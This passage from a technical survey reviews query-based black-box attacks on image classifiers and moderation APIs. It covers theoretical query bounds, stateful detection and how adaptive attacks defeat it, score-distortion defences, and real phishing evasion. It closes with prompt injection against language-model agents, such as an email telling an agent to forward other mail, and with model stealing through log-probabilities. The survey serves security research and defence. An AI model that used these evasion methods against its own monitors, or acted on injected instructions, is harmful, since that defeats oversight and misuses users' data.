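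If a detector has 1,000 features and the attacker knows the lowest cost only to within a factor of 1,024, ten steps narrow that factor to 1.01. Each step takes at most 2,000 queries, so the attack needs at most 20,000. Nelson and colleagues search some directions in depth before checking the others, which makes the query count grow as *L* + √*L* · *D* instead of *L* · *D*, where *L* is the number of steps and *D* is the number of features. They also prove that no method can guarantee success against every classifier of this type with fewer queries than the larger of *L* and *D*, which is 1,000 here.

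The attacker needs only one input that evades the classifier with small changes, and can find it without learning the whole boundary. Learning the boundary of a general convex class can take exponentially many queries.

The problem is harder if the passed class is convex, because the diamond can touch that class even when none of its corners do. Nelson and colleagues use a random walk inside the passed class, which takes about *D*⁵ queries. For 1,000 features that's 10¹⁵ queries, or a trillion dollars at the moderation company's prices. So an attack can be impractical even if it needs only polynomially many queries, although a more efficient method may exist. If the blocked class is convex and distance is measured in ℓ2 instead, the attacker may need exponentially many queries, because a ball has no corners to check.

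These results assume a fixed classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, and an attacker who can query any combination of feature values. The moderation API doesn't allow every combination, because colour values only go from 0 to 255. A corner of the diamond would be a picture with one colour value changed by much more than that range allows.

### What an honest tester can find out

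A customer or auditor with query access has much the same problem as an attacker. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, ask when such a tester can estimate what share of inputs is open to attack. Suppose the inputs are points in a plane and the classifier divides them with a straight line. If the attacker's changes are limited in ℓ1, the allowed changes form a diamond around each point. The tester can then check whether a point is open to attack with five queries, one for the point itself and four for the diamond's corners.

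If the limit is ℓ2, the diamond becomes a circle, and no fixed number of queries is enough because the boundary can cut off a slice too thin to contain any point the tester tried. Ashtiani and colleagues get around this by letting the tester be slightly imprecise about the circle's radius. If the radius may be off by a fraction *γ*, around π/√*γ* queries per point are enough, or about 31 for a tolerance of 1%.

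Tolerance doesn't always help. If a classifier gives one label to a single point and the other label to everything else, the tester will almost certainly never find that point, so it can't tell whether the point lies within reach of a given input. An attacker who has only queries would have the same trouble, so a model can have adversarial examples that neither is likely to find.

Ashtiani and colleagues also show that if an attacker can always find an adversarial example when one exists, using few queries, then a defender can learn a robust classifier of the same type from a modest number of training examples. This holds for classes of classifiers that are "properly compressible", which roughly means that a small part of the training data is enough to reconstruct a good classifier. The result covers only the amount of data needed, and doesn't guarantee that training is computationally feasible.

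### Half the error of an all-knowing attacker

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) sets a less strict goal than finding every adversarial example. Let *η* be the share of inputs on which an attacker who knew the classifier exactly could cause an error with changes within the perturbation budget. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can cause errors on at least *η*/2 of the inputs, with a probability of at least 0.99 over the random choice of training data. If an attacker with full knowledge could get 40% of violent pictures past the moderation API, an attacker with queries has to get at least 20% past it.

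In an attack through a trained substitute, the attacker sends all the queries first and then has to commit to a rule for altering every possible input, with no further access to the model. The query count is per model, so it isn't comparable with the 11,550 queries that NES needed for a single picture.

Głuch and Urbanke give this attacker unlimited computing power and knowledge of the task, the correct answers and the learning algorithm. The attacker lacks only the training set and any random choices made during training. An attacker who knew those too could rebuild the classifier and would need no queries.

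Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound for classifiers with two classes:

*q* ≥ log₂((1 − *κ*) / *s*)

Here *q* is the number of queries and *κ* is the risk of failure the attacker accepts, which is 0.01 in the definition above. Each rule for altering inputs succeeds against some share of the classifiers that training could have produced, weighted by how likely they are, and *s* is the largest share that any single rule achieves.

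The bound comes from counting. With *q* yes-or-no answers, the attacker can see at most 2^*q* different sequences of answers, and so can end up with at most that many rules. Each rule works against at most a share *s* of the possible classifiers, so together they cover a share of at most 2^*q* · *s*, which must be at least 1 − *κ*.

If the best rule works against only one in 2²⁰ classifiers, or about one in a million, the bound is log₂(0.99 · 2²⁰), which rounds up to 20 queries. At the moderation company's prices, 20 queries cost two cents. The bound would reach a million queries, which would cost $1,000, only if the best rule worked against just one in 2^1,000,000 classifiers.

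The 20 queries are a minimum, so the real number could be far higher. An attacker could also get lucky with fewer queries. The probability of success is at most 1 in 32 with 15 queries and at most 1 in 2 with 19. An attacker who gets 19% of the pictures through in the example above counts as having failed, although the photo-sharing site would probably consider the attack a success.

The bound also shrinks when the API can return more distinct answers. If it returned one of four labels, the same counting would give 10 queries instead of 20. Google's moderation service can give 3,125 different answers, which would reduce the bound to 2.

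Transfer attacks show why Theorem 1 gives such a weak bound for ordinary neural networks. If a single rule fools half of the networks that training could produce, *s* is 0.5 and the bound is one query. Pictures prepared on public models often fool other models, which suggests that *s* is often large.

### Nearest neighbours and quadratic networks

Głuch and Urbanke prove a stronger bound for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. In their artificial task, the inputs lie on two parallel line segments, one for each class, and the classifier makes mistakes where one segment has a gap in its training examples. Each gap depends only on the examples around it, so a query in one place reveals nothing about gaps far away. The attacker therefore has to explore the whole length of the segments, and the number of queries needed grows at least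 in proportion to the number of training examples, *m*.

A linear classifier on the same task learns a single straight line between the segments, which the attacker can locate with two binary searches, however large *m* is. The number of queries an attack needs can therefore depend more on the learning algorithm than on the amount of training data.

The other example is a quadratic network, a small neural network that squares the values in its hidden layer. It has to separate points on a sphere of radius 1 from those on a sphere of radius 1.3, in *d* dimensions, and it learns an ellipsoid as the boundary. In an earlier experiment with 500 dimensions and a million training examples, such a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet changes of about 0.18 could make it misclassify half of the inputs.

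Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attacker needs on the order of *d* queries. They prove this only for a simplified model, in which the errors all lie in one randomly placed cap of a sphere, and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. Since it takes about *d*² numbers to describe an ellipsoid, they expect an attack with about *d*² queries to work. For *d* = 500 dimensions, ignoring the constant factors that the theory leaves open, an attack would need between 500 and 250,000 queries and cost between 50 cents and $250.

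Both proofs require the attacker to reach a share 1 − *λ* of the attainable error, which is harder than reaching half of it. The theorems establish only that a suitable *λ* exists. Reaching half might take fewer queries.

Accuracy also gives some protection. Głuch and Urbanke prove a lower bound of log₂(*η* / 3*Cδ*) queries, where *δ* is the ordinary error rate and *C* measures how unevenly the errors fall. The bound holds if no input near the data is misclassified for more than a share *Cδ* of the possible training sets. With *C* = 1 and *η* = 0.5, the bound is 5 queries at an error rate of 1% and only 64 at an error rate of 10⁻²⁰.

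### Bits per answer

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a formula for language models that depends on how much each answer reveals. The attacker wants to find out some property *T*, such as whether an attack will succeed or what a hidden text contains. If each answer provides *I* bits of information about *T*, they claim that the attacker needs at least

*N* = log₂(1 / error) / *I*

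queries, where the error is the chance of failure that the attacker accepts. For an error of 0.01, log₂(100) is about 6.6, so the attacker needs about 66 queries at 0.1 bits each and 11 at 0.6 bits. Doubling the information halves the number of queries, whereas accepting ten times less error adds only 3.3 bits to the total.

The tests covered seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4, with a limit of 2,000 queries per attack. Each attack was meant to extract the developer's hidden instructions, get past safety restrictions, or recover text that the model was supposed to have forgotten. In NIST's terms, these are confidentiality breaches or misuse, so the measurements don't directly concern integrity.

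| What the attacker sees | Queries needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 1,000 |
| The answer and the model's numerical scores for its words | 100 |
| The answer and the model's written reasoning | A few dozen |

For attacks that adapt to earlier answers, the number of queries needed was nearly inversely proportional to the estimated information. The theory predicts a slope of −1 on a log-log plot, and the slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03. Attacks that only rephrased a fixed set of requests had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, so they made little use of the extra information.

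The experiments support the practical point that showing attackers more makes these attacks faster, but the formula is flawed. If *T* is the result of a coin flip and the first answer reveals it exactly, then *I* is 1 bit and one query is enough. For an error of 0.01, though, the formula gives a minimum of 6.6. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of a wrong guess to the information still missing, but that result doesn't justify the step that introduces log₂(1 / error). For a coin flip and the same error, the inequality requires only about 0.92 bits in total, which means at least 10 queries at 0.1 bits each, or 2 at 0.6 bits, instead of 66 and 11.

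For long hidden texts the formula errs in the other direction. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a version for a text that could be any of *K* possibilities, and this one does follow from Fano's inequality if all of them are equally likely:

*N* ≥ ((1 − error) · log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*

If the text contains 200 bits of uncertainty, an attacker who gets 0.6 bits per answer needs at least 329 queries, about 30 times the number the simpler formula gives.

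The measurements also have problems. For adaptive attacks, the theorem uses the maximum information that any possible query could reveal, but the experiments estimate the information from the queries the attacks actually sent. Kaneko and Baldwin also compute success from the model's reply, which is part of what the attacker sees. If the success result and the reply the attacker sees come from the same query, the reply already determines whether the attack succeeded, so scores or reasoning can't add any information about that.

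Some of the inverse relationship may then be automatic, because rare success would produce both a low information estimate and a high query count whether or not the theory is right. An outcome that occurs once in 1,000 queries carries at most 0.011 bits per query, while one that occurs once in 10 carries up to 0.47.

An integrity attack also takes more than working out a property, because an attacker on the moderation API who knows that the current picture will fail still has to find one that passes.

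### Proven bounds and real services

| Type of classifier | Bound on queries | Kind of bound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, continuous features | Polynomial | Upper | Lowd and Meek |
| Convex blocked class, ℓ1 cost | At least *D* or *L*, whichever is larger; at most of order *L* + √*L* · *D* | Both | Nelson and colleagues |
| Convex passed class, ℓ1 cost | About *D*⁵ | Upper | Nelson and colleagues |
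| Nearest neighbour, on two line segments | Order *m* | Lower | Głuch and Urbanke |
| Simplified quadratic network | Order *d* | Lower | Głuch and Urbanke |

Of these, linear classifiers are most clearly in commercial use, as spam filters, and the result for them favours the attacker. None of these works proves a useful lower bound on the queries needed for an integrity attack on a language model or on the kind of deep network a moderation company would use. The lower bound of *D* queries for convex classes doesn't apply to these models, because it assumes the worst classifier in the family and an attacker who insists on a nearly optimal result. Square Attack needs only a misclassified picture within the distortion budget, and often finds one with far fewer queries than the picture has pixel values.

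The nearest-neighbour bound comes closest to being high enough to deter an attacker. If it held for pictures with a constant factor of one, attacking a classifier with a million training examples would cost about $1,000. That might deter someone who wants to post a single picture, but the attacker pays it once and can then alter any number of pictures. Nearest-neighbour methods also need enormous amounts of data in high dimensions. For the two spheres, Głuch and Urbanke note that the number of examples may have to grow faster than exponentially with *d*.

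They also describe a defence that adds randomness to the boundary of any accurate two-class classifier and at most doubles its ordinary error rate. It guarantees that an attack needs at least on the order of *w* / (√*d* · *ε*) queries, where *w* is the distance between the classes and *ε* is the attacker's ℓ2 budget. For a picture with 150,528 values, √*d* is about 388. To guarantee around 1,000 queries, again ignoring constant factors, the attacker's changes would have to be smaller than 1/388,000 of the distance between the classes. Against changes of 1% of that distance, the guarantee falls below a single query.

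Głuch and Urbanke suggest that a defence guaranteed to force an attacker to make a number of queries exponential in *d* would arguably solve the whole problem, but nobody has built one. In practice, models can still resist attacks better than any theorem guarantees. For example, an adversarially trained model withstood most of RIBA's attacks.

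## Query limits, monitoring and attacks seen on deployed services

No theorem guarantees that an attack on a modern classifier takes many queries, so providers have to make attacks difficult or risky in other ways. They mostly use measures outside the model, each of which hinders a different part of an attack and has some drawback for honest users.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it costs honest users |
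|---|---|---|
| Price per query | Long searches | A bill that grows with their traffic |
| Rate limit | Finishing a search quickly | Delays when traffic peaks |
| Identity check | Opening many accounts | Waiting, paperwork and some privacy |
| Preprocessing, such as shrinking or recompressing | Changes that depend on exact pixel values | Mistakes about small details, such as lettering |
| Coarser answers | Seeing whether a small change helped | No way to set their own threshold or rank doubtful cases |
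| Human review | Getting a visibly violent picture past the last check | Slower decisions and higher prices |
| Query records | Sending many similar queries unnoticed | Some privacy, and occasional false alarms |

Charging more per query does little on its own to deter attacks, because honest customers send far more queries than an attacker needs. At $1 per thousand queries, a photo-sharing site that checks a million pictures a day pays its moderation company $1,000 a day. An attacker pays $2.86 for 2,859 queries, the median for a targeted Square Attack on Inception-v3. If the company raised its price tenfold, the site would pay another $9,000 a day and the attacker another $26 per picture.

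Rate limits have the same problem. The site sends about 700 pictures a minute, and a limit that allows this would let an attacker send 2,859 queries in about four minutes. The company could limit new accounts to 1,000 queries a day, which would stretch the attack to three days. But attackers can buy extra accounts, as Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) note in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. Low limits for new accounts therefore work only if the company also makes accounts hard to get.

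Preprocessing can obstruct an attack even when the provider didn't design it as a defence. Real image services accept only whole-number brightness levels, so Debenedetti and colleagues had to make their attack coarser before it worked on a commercial service. The coarser attack produced larger, more visible changes.

Large platforms combine several measures. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The result is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer whose message disappears can't easily tell which layer was responsible.

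### Looking for near-duplicate queries

An attacker who searches by repeated queries has to send many versions of nearly the same picture. NES, for example, sends 50 noisy copies for each gradient estimate. Stateful detection looks for such series:

1. The service reduces each incoming query to a fingerprint, a short summary that stays much the same when the picture changes only slightly.
2. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier queries.
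3. It stores the new fingerprint.
4. If the query is too similar to earlier ones, the service rejects it or closes the account. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced the idea in a 2020 paper. This first version uses a neural network to produce the fingerprints and keeps separate records for each account, as Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) explain in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. It measures the average distance between a new query and the 50 most similar earlier ones and bans the account if that distance is too small.

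An attacker with several accounts can defeat this version of the defense, because each account gets about 50 queries before it is banned. In Feng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, Square Attack needed an average of 2 accounts, NES 18 and HopSkipJump 21. All three attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time.

Blacklight, a 2022 defence, compares each query with those of all customers, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker. It uses hashes, which are short codes computed from data. An ordinary hash of a picture changes completely if one pixel changes. Blacklight therefore rounds the pixel values coarsely, hashes many segments of the picture separately and keeps 50 of the results. If the service rounds values down to multiples of 50, for example, 120 and 123 both become 100. A segment keeps its hash as long as none of its values crosses a multiple of 50,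 and two nearly identical pictures share most of their hashes.

Blacklight rejects near-duplicate queries instead of banning accounts, and it clears its records about once a day. The Blacklight paper estimates that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

The defence also rejects some legitimate queries. With the default settings, Feng and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.2% on about a million small pictures. At that rate, the photo-sharing site would wrongly reject about 2,000 queries a day. The real number could be higher, because the test pictures came from a general collection, whereas a moderation service may receive many cropped or recompressed copies of one popular picture in a day. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* gives the similar example of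 surveillance camera stills, which are nearly identical even when nobody is attacking.

### Stateful detection against adaptive attackers

In its developers' tests, Blacklight stopped every attack, and it also stopped most attempts to disguise the queries, an early adaptive tactic. Feng and colleagues confirmed that this tactic mostly failed. When attackers used it, Square Attack succeeded up to 35% of the time, depending on the defence and the data, and the other attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time.

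They then tested stateful defences against a stronger adaptive attack. The attacker didn't know which defence the service used, or whether it used one, and the defence stayed on throughout. Each attack could make up to 100,000 queries per picture, on 100 pictures. The table gives the success rates on ImageNet for Blacklight and PIHA, another defence that compares hashes across all customers. QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump that chooses its random changes from a smaller set, and SurFree is a label-only attack that doesn't estimate gradients.

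| Attack | Answer it needs | Blacklight, standard attack | Blacklight, adapted attack | PIHA, standard attack | PIHA, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 0% | 100% | 14% | 92% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 0% | 84% | 28% | 87% |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 0% | 50% | 0% | 91% |
| QEBA | Label | 0% | 50% | 0% | 96% |
| SurFree | Label | 0% | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | Label | 0% | 38% | 0% | 46% |

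Blacklight still stopped at least half of the attempts with three of the six attacks. But an attacker can choose which attack to use, so the highest success rate in each column matters most. For every combination of defence and dataset in Feng and colleagues' main comparison, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. That includes a defence for malware detection on industrial devices, although standard SurFree already beat it 91% of the time.

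The defences made attacks need more queries. On CIFAR-10, NES needed about 900 queries against an undefended model and about 1,500 against Blacklight. On ImageNet, the adapted NES attack averaged 10,551 queries, which would cost $10.55 at the moderation company's prices. Feng and colleagues put the cost of the added queries at $1 to $18 on commercial services.

Stateful defences are vulnerable partly because each rejected query gives the attacker information about the defence. A provider could reveal less by answering suspicious queries and reviewing the account later, but by then a short attack may have succeeded.

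Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter on CIFAR-10 by raising its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, so that less similar queries also counted as near-duplicates. Every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. At the higher rate, the photo-sharing site would reject about 9,000 pictures a day instead of 2,000.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection* (2026) proposes a defence in two phases. The first looks for similar queries, using hidden randomness in its fingerprints so that an attacker can't predict which queries will match. The second checks how the model's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores. Frames from a surveillance camera are also similar to each other, but their scores don't depend on earlier answers. The provider can see the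 full scores, so the second phase works even if the API returns only labels.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection* reports that its new defence detected all attack sequences from four standard attacks, with a false positive rate of at most 6%. Another leading defence detected 97%, with a false positive rate of 42%. The paper also reports that the new defence withstands Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack. These results are encouraging, but that attack predates the defence, and a new one designed around the defence's check on scores might do better.

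A false positive rate of 6% is also high when attacks are rare. Suppose the moderation company checks one sequence of queries from each of 10,000 customers, ten of whom are attackers. The defence would catch all ten but also flag about 600 honest customers, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. The company could use such alarms to decide which accounts to investigate, but not to ban customers automatically.

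### Queries that raise an alarm

Most research counts every query equally. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this misjudges the cost of attacking a service that looks for harmful content, because such a service treats a query it flags as harmful very differently from one it accepts. They propose this formula:

cost = *Q*total · *c*₀ + *Q*flagged · *c*flagged

*Q*total is the total number of queries, and *c*₀ is the basic cost of each one. *Q*flagged is the number of queries that the classifier puts in a forbidden class, and *c*flagged is the extra cost of each of those, such as a share of the cost of replacing a suspended account. Whether a query is flagged depends only on the classifier's answer, so a harmless image that the classifier mistakes for violence counts as flagged, while a successful adversarial example doesn't.

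Debenedetti and colleagues used the published rules of social networks to estimate what flagged and ordinary queries cost an attacker. Facebook restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users upload 1,000 photos to a single album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. From these limits, they conclude that a flagged query probably costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

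Existing attacks send many flagged queries. The table shows the median number of queries that five label-only attacks needed to bring an altered image within an ℓ2 distance of 10 of the original. The attacks targeted ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and a query counted as flagged if the model still gave it the original label. OPT is an early attack that measures the distance to the decision boundary in many directions, and Sign-OPT is a more efficient successor.

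| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| OPT, redesigned | About 1.7 million | 686 |

The first four attacks rank in the same order by flagged queries and by total queries. The last row is a version of OPT that Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned to use ordinary queries in place of flagged ones. It sends the fewest flagged queries of the five attacks and by far the most queries in total. The 1.7 million is a rough estimate, calculated from their statement that the redesign multiplied the ordinary queries by about 352.

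Which attack is cheapest therefore depends on the cost of a flagged query. At the moderation company's price of a tenth of a cent per query, the redesigned attack costs about $1,670 more in ordinary queries than HopSkipJump but makes 267 fewer flagged ones. The redesigned attack is cheaper only if a flagged query costs more than about $6.30, or 6,300 times the price of an ordinary one. This threshold is within the estimated range, which fits Debenedetti and colleagues' view that the benefit of their ℓ2 attacks is uncertain.

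RayS, a label-only attack with an ℓ∞ budget, can be redesigned to trigger fewer flagged queries, though it then needs more queries in total. Debenedetti and colleagues tested both versions on 200 pictures, using a commercial detector that rates sexual images from 1 to 5 and counting ratings of 4 and 5 as flagged. To reduce the median change to about 32 brightness levels, the original attack needed 225 queries per picture, 172 of them flagged, while the redesigned version needed 311, with 79 flagged. With seven violations allowed per account, the original would use up 25 accounts per picture and the redesigned version 12. The changes were noticeable but did not alter what the pictures showed.

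That detector's operator charged the same for every query and had no reason to treat flagged ones as suspicious, since customers use the service to find out which pictures are sexual. The same is true of the moderation company, so an attacker who tests violent pictures through an account there looks like any other customer. Uploading them to the photo-sharing site would soon get the attacker's account closed. Rules about flagged content therefore protect the site only if the attacker can't get the same answers from the company directly.

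These rules also affect honest users. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable photos and the site treats every block as a violation, a user who uploads 1,000 acceptable photos can expect ten violations, enough for a 30-day restriction under a rule like Facebook's.

Score-based attacks usually start from the forbidden picture, so the service flags nearly all their queries until they succeed. An attacker who prepares the picture on a public substitute model triggers no flags before the final attempt, because the target receives nothing until then. Training a substitute on the target's answers falls between the two, because the attacker also needs the target's labels for forbidden pictures.

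### Changing the scores

Some customers need scores, so a provider may prefer to distort them rather than hide them. The distortion should mislead an attacker who compares the scores of slightly different pictures, without changing the label. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) propose changing the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next highest. An untargeted attack tries to shrink this margin until another class scores highest.

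An earlier defence, AAA, divides possible margins into intervals and reverses the order inside each one. If the intervals have length 6, it reports a true margin of 2 as 4 and a true margin of 1 as 5. A picture closer to fooling the model then appears further from doing so, and a standard attack moves in the wrong direction. An attacker who suspects this, however, can reverse the search. A second version of AAA mixes rising and falling sections, but Fu and colleagues found that it also fails against an attacker who switches direction whenever the search stops making progress.

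Dashed Line Defense cuts each interval into narrow strips and alternates between two formulas. With the settings used in the tests, a true margin *L* between 0 and 6 becomes

1.8 + 0.7*L* in every other strip, and 1.8 − 0.3*L* in the strips between them.

Suppose an attacker trying to lower the margin has a picture with a true margin of 2.8, which the API reports as 0.96. Pictures with true margins of 2.7 and 2.6 would be better, but the API reports them as 3.69 and 1.02. Both look worse than the current picture, so the attacker discards them and makes no progress.

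Fu and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 ImageNet images that the models initially classified correctly. They used untargeted Square Attack, both in its standard form and with three adaptive tactics, allowing up to 2,500 queries per image. The table shows the share of images that WideResNet-50 still classified correctly.

| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Most effective of the four attacks |
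|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random noise added to each input | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, first version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, second version | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The first version of AAA looks like the best of the four defences in tests that use only the standard attack, but it is the worst if the attacker adapts. In the row for random noise, the model got 4.2% of the unaltered pictures wrong, so this defence harms honest customers. Dashed Line Defense leaves every label unchanged but makes the scores less useful. For example, a site that blocks pictures above a certain score for "violent" could block one picture and allow another, even though the model's original scores for the two were almost equal.

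Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on how often a standard attack can succeed against a closely related version that chooses between the two formulas at random. If the true margin starts at 6 or more and no step can change it by more than *s*, the probability of success is at most *p*^⌊(6 − *s*)/*s*⌋, even with unlimited queries, where *p* is the chance of using the first formula. With *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5, that is 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%. In the experiment, however, the standard attack also fooled this version on nearly 30% of pictures. Square Attack on real pictures evidently doesn't always meet the proof's conditions on step size and starting margin.

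The defence probably also depends on keeping its settings secret. The first formula always gives values above 1.8 and the second always below, so an attacker who knew the settings could calculate the true margin from the reported one. None of the four attacks tested did this. The defence has no effect on label-only attacks, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, so an attacker can also avoid it by ignoring the scores.

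### What attackers have done in practice

Researchers have repeatedly fooled commercial services in demonstrations, including Ilyas and colleagues' attack on Google Cloud Vision and Debenedetti and colleagues' attack on the image detector. It is much harder to find out whether criminals use such methods.

Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise web pages that imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave inconclusive results for about 9,000 pages, which human experts then had to review.

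Most of these pages were simply unlike anything in the detector's training data. From the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues selected a small number for closer study, and their project page makes screenshots of 100 evasive pages available. Two researchers tried to work out how each page avoided detection. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which uses the same collection, lists the most common tactics:

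| Apparent tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Masking | 3 |

None of these tactics requires a gradient, a substitute model or a long series of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues note that people have known such tricks for decades. But the intent behind them is a guess that only the people who made the pages could confirm. A blurred logo, for example, may be a deliberate attempt to confuse the detector or just a bad copy.

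The pages also show that criminals don't have to keep to a small perturbation budget. A phishing page only has to convince its victim, who probably never compares it with the original. A separate user study tested 126 people on phishing pages that had evaded a real detector. Some of the well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most participants recognised others as fake. A low ℓ∞ distance would be a poor indicator of which pages are dangerous.

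More recent cases look similar. *TraceScope* (2026), which presents a tool for examining suspicious links, describes real phishing pages with generic security warnings and no company logo. One page, aimed at Korean speakers, had only email and password fields and a warning that the account was restricted. Existing logo-based detectors caught between 0% and about 12% of such pages, while TraceScope caught 56%. Attackers also hosted scams on Google Forms so that filters based on a website's reputation would evaluate a trusted Google address.

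In a 2021 competition that gave teams a reason to limit their queries, they had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so using fewer queries may have taken more human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found three that gave a cost in money and none that counted people's time.

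### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Some researchers conclude from the lack of known incidents that the threat is small. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection. It adds that outsiders normally can't query these detectors, and concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit for such systems.

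This doesn't apply to a public API, though it may be right for intrusion detectors. Square Attack and the Boundary Attack use repeated queries and don't compute gradients, so evidence about gradient use is little help in judging attacks of this kind. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not use gradients, but suggests that they could get similar results by trying random changes and keeping the best.

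A successful attack is also hard to recognise. If a violent picture passes the moderation API, the site sees one wrong answer among many, and nothing in the picture shows whether an attacker found it by querying the model or the model made an ordinary mistake. A company that discovered an attack would have little reason to publish it. If victims recognised and reported only one attack in 100, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no reports after 50 successful attacks.

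The phishing study has a similar gap, because it covers only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A skilled attacker wants the detector to confidently pass a page as harmless, but such a page would not have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues are cautious themselves, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

Their economic argument is better evidence than the lack of reports. Attackers choose the easiest method that works, so they have no reason to run thousands of queries while blurring a logo is enough. But if detectors learn to handle blurred and missing logos, a systematic search may become the easiest option left. Researchers disagree about how strong an attacker a test should assume, and the simple methods criminals use today justify assuming a weak one only while those methods keep working.

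## Language models behind a text interface

A language model reads text, and often images, and writes a reply. An attacker with an account can still only send inputs and read outputs. But the perturbation budget, the correct label and the decision boundary, which have clear meanings for a classifier, are much less clear for a model that writes text.

The main integrity attack on these systems is prompt injection, as when a caption causes a moderation model to label a violent picture acceptable. The risk is greatest for agents, which are language models that can act for their users by sending emails, editing files or buying things. A user might ask an agent to summarise the day's emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the others to a stranger. This section includes jailbreaks, which are mostly a form of misuse, only because researchers often test them together with prompt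 injections.

### From labels to text

Image researchers can limit the attacker to changes of at most *ε*, but text has no agreed measure of how large a change is. Replacing "now" with "not" changes one letter and can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning the same. Many prompt injections also have no original text to compare against, because the attacker writes the entire email or web page. A tester can limit the length of the attacker's text, but length doesn't measure how suspicious the text would look to a person, and often no person reads it.

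Knowing the parameters helps an attacker less with text than with images. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an attacker can't shift a token slightly along the gradient the way they can shift a pixel value. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call current gradient attacks on text unreliable because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. One well-known attack of this kind uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise 20 tokens.

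The output is also hard to score. A request for a summary has many good answers, so a tester can't count a reply as wrong just because it differs from a reference. Tests of agents usually avoid this problem by checking actions. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment, gives an agent simulated work such as managing a calendar or a chat channel, and a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. This gives a clear yes or no, but it misses attacks that lead to no visible action, such as one that makes a summary leave out an important fact.

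Language models usually choose each token at random, weighted by the probabilities they calculate, so the same input can produce different replies. An injection therefore has a probability of success rather than a fixed result, and one failure is weak evidence that it doesn't work. An injection that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

### What log-probabilities reveal

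Some APIs return each token of the reply with its log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. They may also return log-probabilities for a few likely alternatives. An attacker can use these numbers, like a classifier's scores, to tell that a change helped even if the written verdict stays the same. For example, if a new caption raises the moderation model's probability for "acceptable" from 0.06 to 0.07, the log-probability rises from −2.81 to −2.66.

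Log-probabilities can also expose part of the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. Their attack worked best when the caller could both see log-probabilities and adjust them with a setting called logit bias. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The paper proposes, among other remedies, refusing requests that use both features. The attack was on confidentiality, but restricting log-probabilities also deprives integrity attackers of a useful signal. In Kaneko and Baldwin's measurements, attackers who saw such scores needed about a tenth as many queries.

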